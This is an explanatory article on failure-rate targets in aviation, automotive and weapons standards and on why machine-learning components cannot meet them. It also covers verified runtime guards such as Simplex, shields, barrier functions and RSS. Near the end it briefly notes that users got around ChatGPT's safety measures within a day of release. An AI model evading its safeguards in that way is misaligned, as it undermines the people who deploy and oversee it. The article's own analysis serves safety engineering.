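*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) guidance for makers of airliners, requires more harmful failures to be rarer. A failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people other than the flight crew may occur no more than about once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). One that would kill two or more people, usually by destroying the aircraft, may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

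The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They reasoned that the systems of a new aircraft should cause at most one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, so they assumed that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

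10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

An older European version of the guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the number 100 as an arbitrary assumption.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, and not to the aircraft as a whole. On the original assumptions, an aircraft could meet the limit for every failure condition and still suffer a catastrophic failure once every 10 million hours. The FAA adds that the figures are not goals for accident rates and that meeting them is not enough for approval. The design must also ensure that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophe.

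For machine learning, the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic may matter more than the limit of one failure in a billion hours. If one misreading by one network could bring down an aircraft, regulators would probably not approve the design, even given convincing evidence that the network misreads only once in a billion hours. The designer would have to add a safeguard that does not depend on the network.

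Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers score each malfunction for severity (up to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters (up to 4) and for how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest of four automotive safety integrity levels, and each point below that lowers the level by one. Unwanted steering at motorway speed scores 10. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct a malfunction, so its malfunctions tend to score 3 for how hard it is to avoid harm.

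For ASIL D the standard sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and for ASIL B and C fewer than 10⁻⁷. These targets cover only random hardware failures, such as a chip burning out, and not cases where a camera system works as designed but mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases, but manufacturers have to propose and justify an acceptable rate themselves.

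### Weapons

The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix to rate the risk of each hazard by its severity and probability. A hazard that could kill one person is catastrophic, the worst of the four severity classes. The standard's example scale measures probability over the life of one item, such as a missile or vehicle. On that scale, a catastrophic hazard is a high risk if its probability is at least one in a thousand, a serious risk if it is between one in a thousand and one in a million, and a medium risk if it is lower.

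A risk's class determines who must accept it. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. The matrix allows any level of risk if a senior enough official accepts it.

A fuze is the device that sets off a warhead. MIL-STD-1316 allows a probability of at most one in a million that a fuze arms or fires before someone deliberately starts its arming sequence. Designers can meet this limit because the standard requires at least two independent safety features. If each feature fails one time in a thousand, and no single cause can disable both, they will both fail one time in a million.

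There appears to be no comparable public limit for errors in identifying targets. Neither MIL-STD-882E nor the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets a maximum rate for mistaking a truck for a tank. Individual programmes can write accuracy requirements into their contracts, and may classify them. Vision software that picked the wrong target once in a hundred attacks would therefore break no published numerical rule, whereas a design whose fuzes went off in storage more than once in a million would. The software's programme would still have to assess the hazard using the risk matrix.

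### Why software has a process instead of a rate

Software fails when it meets a situation that its authors handled wrongly, and it would have failed in that situation on the day they finished it. IEC calls these failures systematic, as opposed to random failures such as a valve wearing out. Software does not wear out, but even a fully deterministic program has a failure rate in use, because nobody controls when it will meet the situations it handles wrongly.

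Many systematic failures begin before anyone writes code. IEC reports a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems at chemical plants and in machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, a change made after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in another 15%, and installation in the rest. The sample is small and the study is old, but the figures suggest that written rules do not guarantee safety, because rules usually do what was specified and the specification was the most common primary cause of these incidents.

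Engineers once found design errors in aircraft systems by testing everything the systems could do. According to the FAA, exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible because nobody can list all their states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers may then rely on development assurance, a planned programme for finding mistakes in the requirements, the design and the code. This work must be more rigorous when the possible outcome is worse.

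For software, most of that work follows the DO-178C standard. Software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to Level A and has to meet 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must check many of them. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level, so an airliner's flight software can satisfy the regulator without anyone having measured how often it fails.

One Level A objective requires testers to show that each condition in a rule can change the result by itself. The drone's waypoint rule, 3 ≤ x ≤ 5 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 2, has four conditions, and five waypoints are enough to test them: (4, 1.5), inside the forbidden rectangle, and (2, 1.5), (6, 1.5), (4, 0.5) and (4, 3), each outside it on a different side. The program gives the right answer for all five, but the rule doesn't cover the path between waypoints. These tests can't reveal that omission, so someone has to notice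 it when reviewing the requirement.

This method can check very little in a neural network. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplications and additions, and processing a handful of images executes every line. According to the National Academies, a learned component's specification is in effect its set of training examples. Reviewers can check whether a written requirement covers flight paths, but they can't check a million photographs in the same way.

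Nobody has shown that meeting the process approach's 71 objectives produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, or any other particular rate. The FAA defends the approach on the grounds that systems built with these methods and fail-safe design have been acceptably safe in service. That is a good reason to accept more software of the same kind, but it is little evidence about software built in a completely different way.

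### 97% accuracy against one error in a billion

The National Academies put the accuracy of the best computer vision system on ImageNet, a standard test in which software names the main object in a photograph, at 97.0%. They give 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for the error rate of a safety-critical system, and conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, repeats the comparison in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*. Taken at face value, the vision system's 3% error rate is 30 million times the safety-critical baseline.

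Neither figure is a sound basis for the comparison. The 97.0% comes from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), whose largest network had the correct label among its five best guesses for 97.0% of the images. Its first guess was right for 84.3%. A car's braking has to depend on a single guess, so the relevant error rate was nearer 16% than 3%. Later networks have passed 90% on the first guess, which still leaves more errors than the 3% in the comparison.

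The report gives no unit for 10⁻⁹. A chapter that repeats the comparison with 95% accuracy attributes failure rates "below 10⁻⁹" to IEC 61508. If this means failures per hour, it is stricter than anything in the standard, whose top level covers 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. Under HSE's guidance, 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is the lowest rate anyone may claim. Calling 10⁻⁹ a common baseline is also inaccurate, because some functions need only SIL 1 or 2.

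A larger problem is that one figure counts errors per image and the other counts failures per hour of a whole system. Converting between them takes some arithmetic. A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 36,000 an hour. At an error rate of 3%, the network gets 1,080 of them wrong:

0.03 × 10 × 3,600 = 1,080 errors per hour

Hardly any of the 1,080 errors would be dangerous. Most would concern a parked car, a shop sign or a tree, or would disappear in the next image a tenth of a second later. If every error were a dangerous failure, the network's failure rate would be about a trillion times too high, a far larger gap than the original comparison implies.

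To see how much depends on the design, suppose that someone steps in front of a car once in every 10 hours of driving. The car's network misses a person in 3% of images, and the car hits the person only if the network misses them in five images in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.03⁵, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁸, and the car hits someone at a rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is close to the aviation figure. If the errors always occur together, because the network keeps missing a person in a dark coat, the chance stays at 3% and the car hits someone about every 333 hours. The two rates differ by a factor of more than a million, although the network's accuracy on single images is the same.

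Real errors fall somewhere in between, and ImageNet results can't show where, because the photographs are unrelated to one another and the score is an average. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the danger is high. A network could raise its average by identifying dog breeds more accurately and still miss pedestrians in dark coats as often as before.

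The committee's advice to design systems that reach the required rate even though their learned parts cannot still holds despite these objections. A car might carry radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) in case the cameras fail. Or the network might output an uncertainty estimate for each image, so that the car can slow down when uncertainty is high. As with the five images, both approaches depend on the second safeguard not failing on the same occasions as the first. That condition also limits what a rule-based guard can add.

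### How many failure-free hours are enough?

If a failure rate depends on the whole system, engineers could in principle measure it by running the system and counting. The statistics show how far this can go. Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

e^(−λn)

Suppose that it has in fact run n hours without a failure. Rates that would have made such a run very unlikely can be ruled out, and by convention "very unlikely" means a probability below 5%. The borderline rate satisfies e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives

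λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but the test does not show that.

Testing to a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for one unit running continuously. A thousand units would need about 342 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

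| Target | Limit | Failure-free record needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, on demand | 10⁻¹ per demand | about 30 demands |
| SIL 4, on demand | 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands |
| Fuze before arming | 10⁻⁶ per fuze | 3 million fuzes |
| Car hardware, ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours |
| Aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |

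Testing can therefore show whether a system meets the least strict failure-rate requirements. A developer could check a SIL 1 shutdown system in a week, provided the test demands resemble real ones. For the strictest requirements, developers cannot finish the test before the product goes on sale.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined the obvious ways to reduce this testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). One is to track how quickly testers find bugs and extrapolate the decline. They found that such models still need impossible amounts of testing when the target failure rate is this low. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours if their failures were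 independent. But testers would have to observe how often the versions fail together to confirm that independence, which takes as long as the original test.

Evidence against independence already existed. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile interceptor written separately, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult.

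Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a failure-free record justifies believing about the future. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate, treating every value as equally likely, then after t hours without failure the probability of surviving another s hours is

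t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the engineers would need 99,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence could help, including experience with similar products, the structure of the design and mathematical proof. They did not think that any of it, alone or combined, could justify claiming a failure rate near 10⁻⁹. In their view, a program might well be that reliable, but nobody could know it beforehand.

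Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers, which is a much easier target. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour. Real fleets have only recently covered distances of that order.

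Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing this if the cars' fatality rate were really 20% below the human one. Injuries are more common than deaths, so the same improvement in the injury rate could be shown much sooner, after 161 million miles, or a little over seven years.

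At 25 miles an hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. Society tolerates this rate from drivers, although it is about 270 times the FAA's limit for one catastrophic failure condition. An argument that switches between "as safe as a human" and "safe enough for an airliner" without stating units can therefore be badly wrong.

### Rule-based software and changes after testing

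This arithmetic does not depend on how the software was built. Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini were all writing about hand-written programs. Flying 1,000 hours without a fault provides the same statistical evidence of reliability for a rule-based autopilot as for a neural network.

Rule-based software has an advantage in the other kinds of evidence. An engineer can reason about the waypoint rule for every possible x and y at once, without test flights, and formal verification extends this to larger programs. Such reasoning can replace billions of hours of testing, but it doesn't show whether the specification is right, and the British incident study suggests that much of the risk comes from wrong specifications.

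Test hours are also evidence only about the system and conditions tested. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned to fly by trial and error and beat a Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outperformed them. Successful laps on the old track would not have predicted the drones' performance on the new one. Likewise, a targeting system's good record in one desert does not show how it will perform in a city.

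A new software version raises the same difficulty. A thousand units running continuously for a month accumulate 730,000 hours of operation. If the developer replaces the software every month and restarts the count each time, the developer cannot demonstrate a failure rate below about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for any version, which would be enough for SIL 1 but no higher level.

Whether the count must start again is partly a matter of engineering judgement. For a modified aircraft, the FAA asks at least for an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis, which may still hold. With hand-written code, an engineer can often show that a change to the cabin lighting program cannot affect the flight controls. Retraining a network can alter every weight in it, so a network that improves in fog may make new errors in sunshine. The developer can rerun old tests, but can't identify a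 part of the network that stayed the same. Frequent updates therefore make this kind of evidence harder to collect.

### Standards that admit machine learning

Most safety standards predate current AI methods, and the National Academies note that some forbid certain uses of machine learning. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above.

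ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives non-binding guidance and sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I with existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and supply extra evidence for them. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also distinguishes systems by what the AI does, since a network that advises an engineer needs less scrutiny than one that closes a valve.

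The next edition of IEC 61508 will use these classes. IEC lists artificial intelligence among the clarifications to the standard's scope. In a draft from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies to Class I software directly and to Class II only together with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is also unfinished. ISO/IEC closed a round of comments on the third part of that document, which contains worked examples, in April 2026. The final text of the software part of IEC 61508 reached the formal approval stage in June 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the new edition in early 2027.

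ISO/PAS 8800, published for carmakers in December 2024, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with requirements for AI, including how developers choose and check their training data and how they monitor the system on the road. Developers must argue, with reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the specification sets no minimum accuracy. This is probably wise, because accuracy on single images is a poor measure of how a moving car will behave. However, it means that regulators have to judge the argument without a numerical threshold.

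In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or shares tasks with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. DO-178C links requirements to code, whereas the agency asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned evidence about the data, the training and the model's performance on unseen cases. It proposed draft rules for consultation in November 2025. The engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have spent several years on a joint standard for developing such systems (SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324). The standard focuses on models that developers train beforehand and then freeze, so that the model used in flight is the same one engineers examined.

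## How rule-based guards work and what can be proved about them

Freezing a network before certification keeps it from changing but does not show that it is reliable enough. Engineers can instead put a guard between the network and the machine and prove properties of the guard. Because the guard checks every command before it takes effect, the proof can cover any command the network might produce without examining how the network works. The proof still depends on its assumptions about the machine and its surroundings.

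### Simplex: handing over to a backup

In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor tests a switching condition at short intervals. When the condition fails, the monitor gives control to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. Slagel, White and colleagues apply this design to drones at NASA in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one of their examples, one drone follows another and must never come closer than a set distance.

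The monitor can't wait until the drones are too close, because the follower needs room to slow down. Suppose the minimum distance is 50 metres. The follower can fly up to 10 m/s faster than the leader and slows down at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the gap every half second. In the worst case, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before the next check and by another 25 while the follower brakes:

10 × 0.5 + 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 30 metres

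The backup must therefore take over once the gap falls to 80 metres.

Slagel and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that any Simplex system is safe if it meets three conditions. The system must start in a safe state. Between two checks, the advanced controller must be unable to break the safety rule or to reach a state that the backup can't handle. Once the backup has control, it must keep the system safe for as long as it runs. For the two drones, these conditions require limits on their speeds but no information about how the network chooses a speed. While working on the proof, the researchers also found that the time between sensor readings needed an upper limit.

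### Shielding: filtering out unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. In a physical machine, the errors can be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adds a filter called a shield, which a computer derives from a written safety rule before training starts.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The learning system opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The engineers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so part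 of the specification reads:

G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

G((open and X close) → (XX close and XXX close))

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more one-second steps.

To build the shield, the computer treats control of the tank as a game against the water, with 602 states. It marks as lost every state that breaks a rule. Then it also marks as lost any state in which every available action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states are those from which the controller can stay safe whatever the water does. In each of them, the shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

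The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time, raising the level from 93 to 99. A rule that reacted only at 99 litres would therefore be too late. Similarly, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

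In Alshiekh and colleagues' design, the shield can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The shield must stay in place after training, because penalizing the learner for each unsafe choice does not guarantee that the trained system will no longer make them.

They prove that the shield enforces the rule and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model of the environment. Both results depend on that model. If a faulty pipe delivered 3 litres per second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102.

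### Control barrier functions: the smallest correction

A Simplex monitor either leaves the network in full control or takes all control away from it. Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the boundary of the safe region and negative outside it. For the drone that must stay out of a rectangular zone, if it approaches from the west, h could be how many metres west of the zone's western edge it is.

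Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s. Under mild conditions, a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it if h is not falling at the moment it reaches zero. But a drone that flew at full speed until h reached zero would have to stop instantly. The modern condition therefore limits the approach everywhere:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

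Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number the engineers choose. h can fall quickly far from the edge and only slowly close to it, and at the edge it cannot fall at all.

With α = 0.5 per second, a drone 20 metres from the zone may approach it at up to 10 m/s, and a drone 4 metres away at up to 2 m/s. If the network commands 15 m/s towards the zone from 20 metres away, the guard looks for the permitted speed u that is closest to the command:

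minimise (u − 15)² subject to u ≤ 0.5 × 20

The answer is 10 m/s. A command of 8 m/s would pass unchanged. For a machine with several controls, the computer solves a larger problem of the same kind, called a quadratic program, every time the network issues a command. Ames and colleagues also show that if noise or a modelling error pushes the machine out of the safe region, the condition brings it back by forcing the negative h to rise.

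The proof holds only if the machine can carry out the correction. At 40 metres from the zone, the same rule permits 20 m/s. A drone that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 67 metres to stop from that speed, so it would stop 27 metres inside the zone. The engineers should have chosen a function that accounts for braking distance.

Finding such a function is difficult for a complicated machine with limited control power. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. They count the state as safe only if the manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits and bring it back to a known safe condition, such as level flight. As the margin shrinks, their guard mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's or network's command. They have flown the guard on an F-16 fighter.

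### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a rule for cars

A self-driving car on a busy motorway can't rule out a crash, because a neighbouring driver can always steer into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, therefore aim for a narrower guarantee. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that a self-driving car never causes an accident, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits. It expresses five common-sense rules, such as "do not hit someone from behind", as formulas.

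To find a safe following distance, they consider the worst permitted case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The minimum gap is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² ÷ (2·b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_max)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b_min is the braking it guarantees and b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

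Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking of at least 4 and at most 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and reaches 21.5 m/s, then needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore

10.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

Under RSS, the situation is dangerous as soon as the gap falls below this value, and the rear car must then brake at 4 m/s² or more once its response time has passed. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is by induction. Each dangerous period begins with a sufficient gap and ends when the gap is sufficient again or the rear car has stopped, and no collision can happen during or between these periods.

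*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has since checked this kind of reasoning by computer, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. The paper also translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, so that the model can be tested in simulation.

### What each proof assumes

All four designs need a correct model of the physics, accurate sensor readings, a complete specification and a fallback that works from the current state, though these requirements take different forms in each.

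| Design | Physics | Sensor readings | Specification | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Limits on speed and acceleration | The state at each check | The safety rule, such as a minimum distance | A backup controller that is safe from every handover state |
| Shielding | A model that includes everything the environment can do | The category the state falls in, such as "level above 99" | The temporal-logic formula | At least one safe action, which exists if the system starts in a winning state |
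| Control barrier function | The machine's equations of motion | The full state, including speeds | The function h | Enough control power to satisfy the condition |
| RSS | Limits on braking and acceleration, including other drivers' | Distances and speeds of other cars | The formulas for safe distance and right of way | Brakes that deliver the guaranteed deceleration |

Each requirement can fail even when the mathematics is correct. If the front car in the RSS example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that does only the minimum the rule requires hits it. If a wet road reduces the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe gap grows from 43 to 62 metres. A car that still uses the dry-road figure may follow too closely, because its proof applies only to the dry road.

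A proof that a guard enforces its rules cannot show whether a rule is missing. For example, a guard that only keeps a drone out of a rectangular no-fly zone will not stop it from hitting a crane outside that zone.

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations from NASA, addresses several of these weaknesses. It recommends that engineers verify that the backup is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might switch to it, and check that the guard's real operating domain matches the one its designers assumed. The backup is a particular difficulty for aircraft because an aeroplane has to keep flying, whereas a delivery robot can usually stop. A backup that is safe at 3,000 metres may also be useless at 30 metres.

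### The price of caution

Engineers can protect a guard against modelling errors by making its assumptions more pessimistic. In the RSS example, they could assume that the car in front might stop instantly, which would increase the safe gap from 43 metres to 68. With cars 5 metres long travelling at 20 m/s, a lane could then carry about 980 cars an hour, down from about 1,500. Human drivers would also keep moving into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such defensive driving would block traffic and confuse other drivers, and that regulators should set the values used in the assumptions. That rightly makes the acceptable level of caution a public decision, but the proof gives no basis for choosing that level.

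A cautious guard also reduces the benefit of the learned component. If the backup takes over whenever the network attempts something difficult, the system handles difficult situations only as well as the backup does. Carchidi's objection to isolating learned components has some force in this form.

Researchers have made guards less intrusive. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* describes a method that calculates the switching condition automatically. Its developers tested it on simulated microgrids (small local electricity networks), with neural networks as the advanced controllers. When a neural network behaved unsafely, the switch came on average only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred. The method also works with approximate equations of motion if engineers can bound the error. Singletary and colleagues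 pursue a similar aim with blending, which leaves a pilot or neural network with part of the control near a limit.

Shields face the same trade-off when nobody knows exactly how the environment behaves. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) write that existing shields typically assume the relevant probabilities are known, which is seldom true. Their shield instead uses a set of possible probabilities, estimated from samples, and requires the rule to hold with a chosen probability even in the worst case within the set. They prove that it permits every policy that is safe in this sense and no others. With little data, however, the set is wide and the shield has to forbid a lot.

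### The arithmetic of a guarded system

A guarded machine can cause harm in two ways. The network may issue a dangerous command that the guard misses, or the guard itself may create a hazard:

hazard rate = (rate of dangerous commands × share missed) + hazards the guard causes

Suppose a network issues one dangerous command every 100 hours, and the guard misses one in a thousand. Leaving aside hazards from the guard, a dangerous command gets through once in 100,000 hours:

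10⁻² per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is a thousandfold improvement, but the rate is still 10,000 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic failure condition. To reach that limit with the same network, the guard must miss no more than one dangerous command in ten million.

By the rule of three, a guard must stop 30 million dangerous commands without a miss before engineers can be 95% confident that it misses at most one in 10 million. If they wait for the network to produce these commands in service, at one per 100 hours, they need 3 billion hours, the same as they would have needed without a guard. The guard makes safety easier to show only because engineers can examine it separately from the network. They can prove its logic correct, or feed it 30 million artificial commands, which takes about three and a half days at 100 per second. But the artificial commands must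 cover the kinds of mistake that the network actually makes.

The fewer dangerous commands the network issues, the less reliable the guard has to be. If dangerous commands occur once in 10,000 hours, the guard can miss one in 100,000 of them and still meet the limit. Brat and Pai therefore insist that using a guard does not remove the duty to check the component it protects against.

Any hazard a guard introduces adds to the system's total risk. Suppose a guard intervenes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, by braking hard for an object that isn't there, and one in 10,000 of these interventions causes a serious accident. That adds 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per hour, a hundred times the aviation limit, even if the guard never misses a dangerous command. Brat and Pai want a guard to be simpler than the system it observes, and require safety analysts to include the hazards it introduces.

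### How a shared sensor defeats the guard

The formula works only if the share of missed commands stays small for every kind of failure. Suppose the drone's network and its guard share a satellite receiver, and once in 100,000 hours the receiver reports a position half a kilometre west of the true one without warning. The network steers towards the forbidden zone because the reported position is well clear of it. The guard uses the same wrong position to calculate the distance to the zone, so it lets the command through.

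If each such fault takes the drone into the zone, the hazard rate can't fall below 10⁻⁵ per hour, even with a flawless guard. One dangerous command in a thousand now comes from a fault that the guard cannot catch. Proving the guard's logic correct doesn't lower this limit, because the fault lies outside that logic.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a component and its backup. Brat and Pai recommend that the monitor keep working under conditions that make the observed system fail, and that the two be as independent as possible. A second sensor helps, but two receivers of the same model can fail together when someone jams the satellite signal. Suppose two sensors each fail silently for one hour in every 10,000. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If just 1% of the failures have a common cause, those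 failures alone defeat both sensors at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times as often.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on independence to make their car's sensing testable. They propose to reach 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour using recordings of the order of 100,000 hours of driving, instead of a billion hours or more. The rule of three shows how this could work. A sensing system with no dangerous error in 100,000 hours has a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with 95% confidence. Two independent systems would then both fail in the same hour at a rate below

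(3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 9 × 10⁻¹⁰

The saving is very large, but it depends entirely on the assumption that failures are independent. Cameras and radar work on different physical principles, so they probably fail together less often than two cameras would. However, 100,000 hours of recordings can't confirm independence at this level. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with separately written programs.

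### Proofs about the network itself

Engineers could omit some of these guards if they could prove that the network is safe. They can prove precise safety properties of small networks. A typical property for a collision-avoidance network is that it never indicates the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds.

Many networks consist of neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Once a solver assumes one of these two cases for every neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to handle. But a network of 300 such neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, so the solver has to rule out huge groups of combinations at once. This becomes harder as the network grows, which is why exact proofs are limited in practice to networks of a few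 thousand neurons.

A faster but less precise approach calculates a range for each neuron instead of an exact value. Suppose one part of a network computes a − b, where a and b both equal the same input, which lies between 0 and 1. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks the two ranges separately can only show that it lies between −1 and 1. This imprecision accumulates from layer to layer, so the method may fail to prove a true property, although it never proves a false one.

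*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, states that formal verification has serious scalability problems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. For example, engineers can define "no pixel changes by more than 1%" exactly and prove that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout that range, but they have no formula for "a picture that contains a pedestrian". The report adds that much of the work on robust vision considers small mathematical changes to an image, whereas real changes come from rain, fog or someone altering the scene.

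Progress may come from proving properties of a controller together with the machine it controls, without analysing every neuron in full. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann concedes that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible, and proposes neural certificates instead. One network controls the grid, and a second learns a function that serves the same purpose as h in a control barrier function. If a checker confirms that the function satisfies the required condition throughout the operating range, the grid is stable, regardless of how the function was found. Checking the function takes much less computation than finding it, and a small, trusted program can do it. The checker still needs a correct model of the grid.

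### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Could the same approach make much more general AI systems safe? Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that it could. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
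- A verifier produces a proof, or at least a firm upper limit on the probability of a violation.

An RSS-guarded car already has simple versions of all three. Its world model consists of the limits on braking and acceleration, its specification forbids causing a collision, and the induction proof shows that the car meets the specification if those limits hold. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this to systems such as household robots and medical advisers. They grade specifications from 0 (no specification) to 7 (one that encodes "all things that humans might want, in all contexts"). Hand-written rules for limited properties, like those in a shield or RSS, are at level 3.

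They argue mainly that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI's model was evaluated for months, but users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release. An enemy or a criminal will search for the inputs that testers missed. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut failures to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, though bridge engineers also had decades of collapses to learn from.

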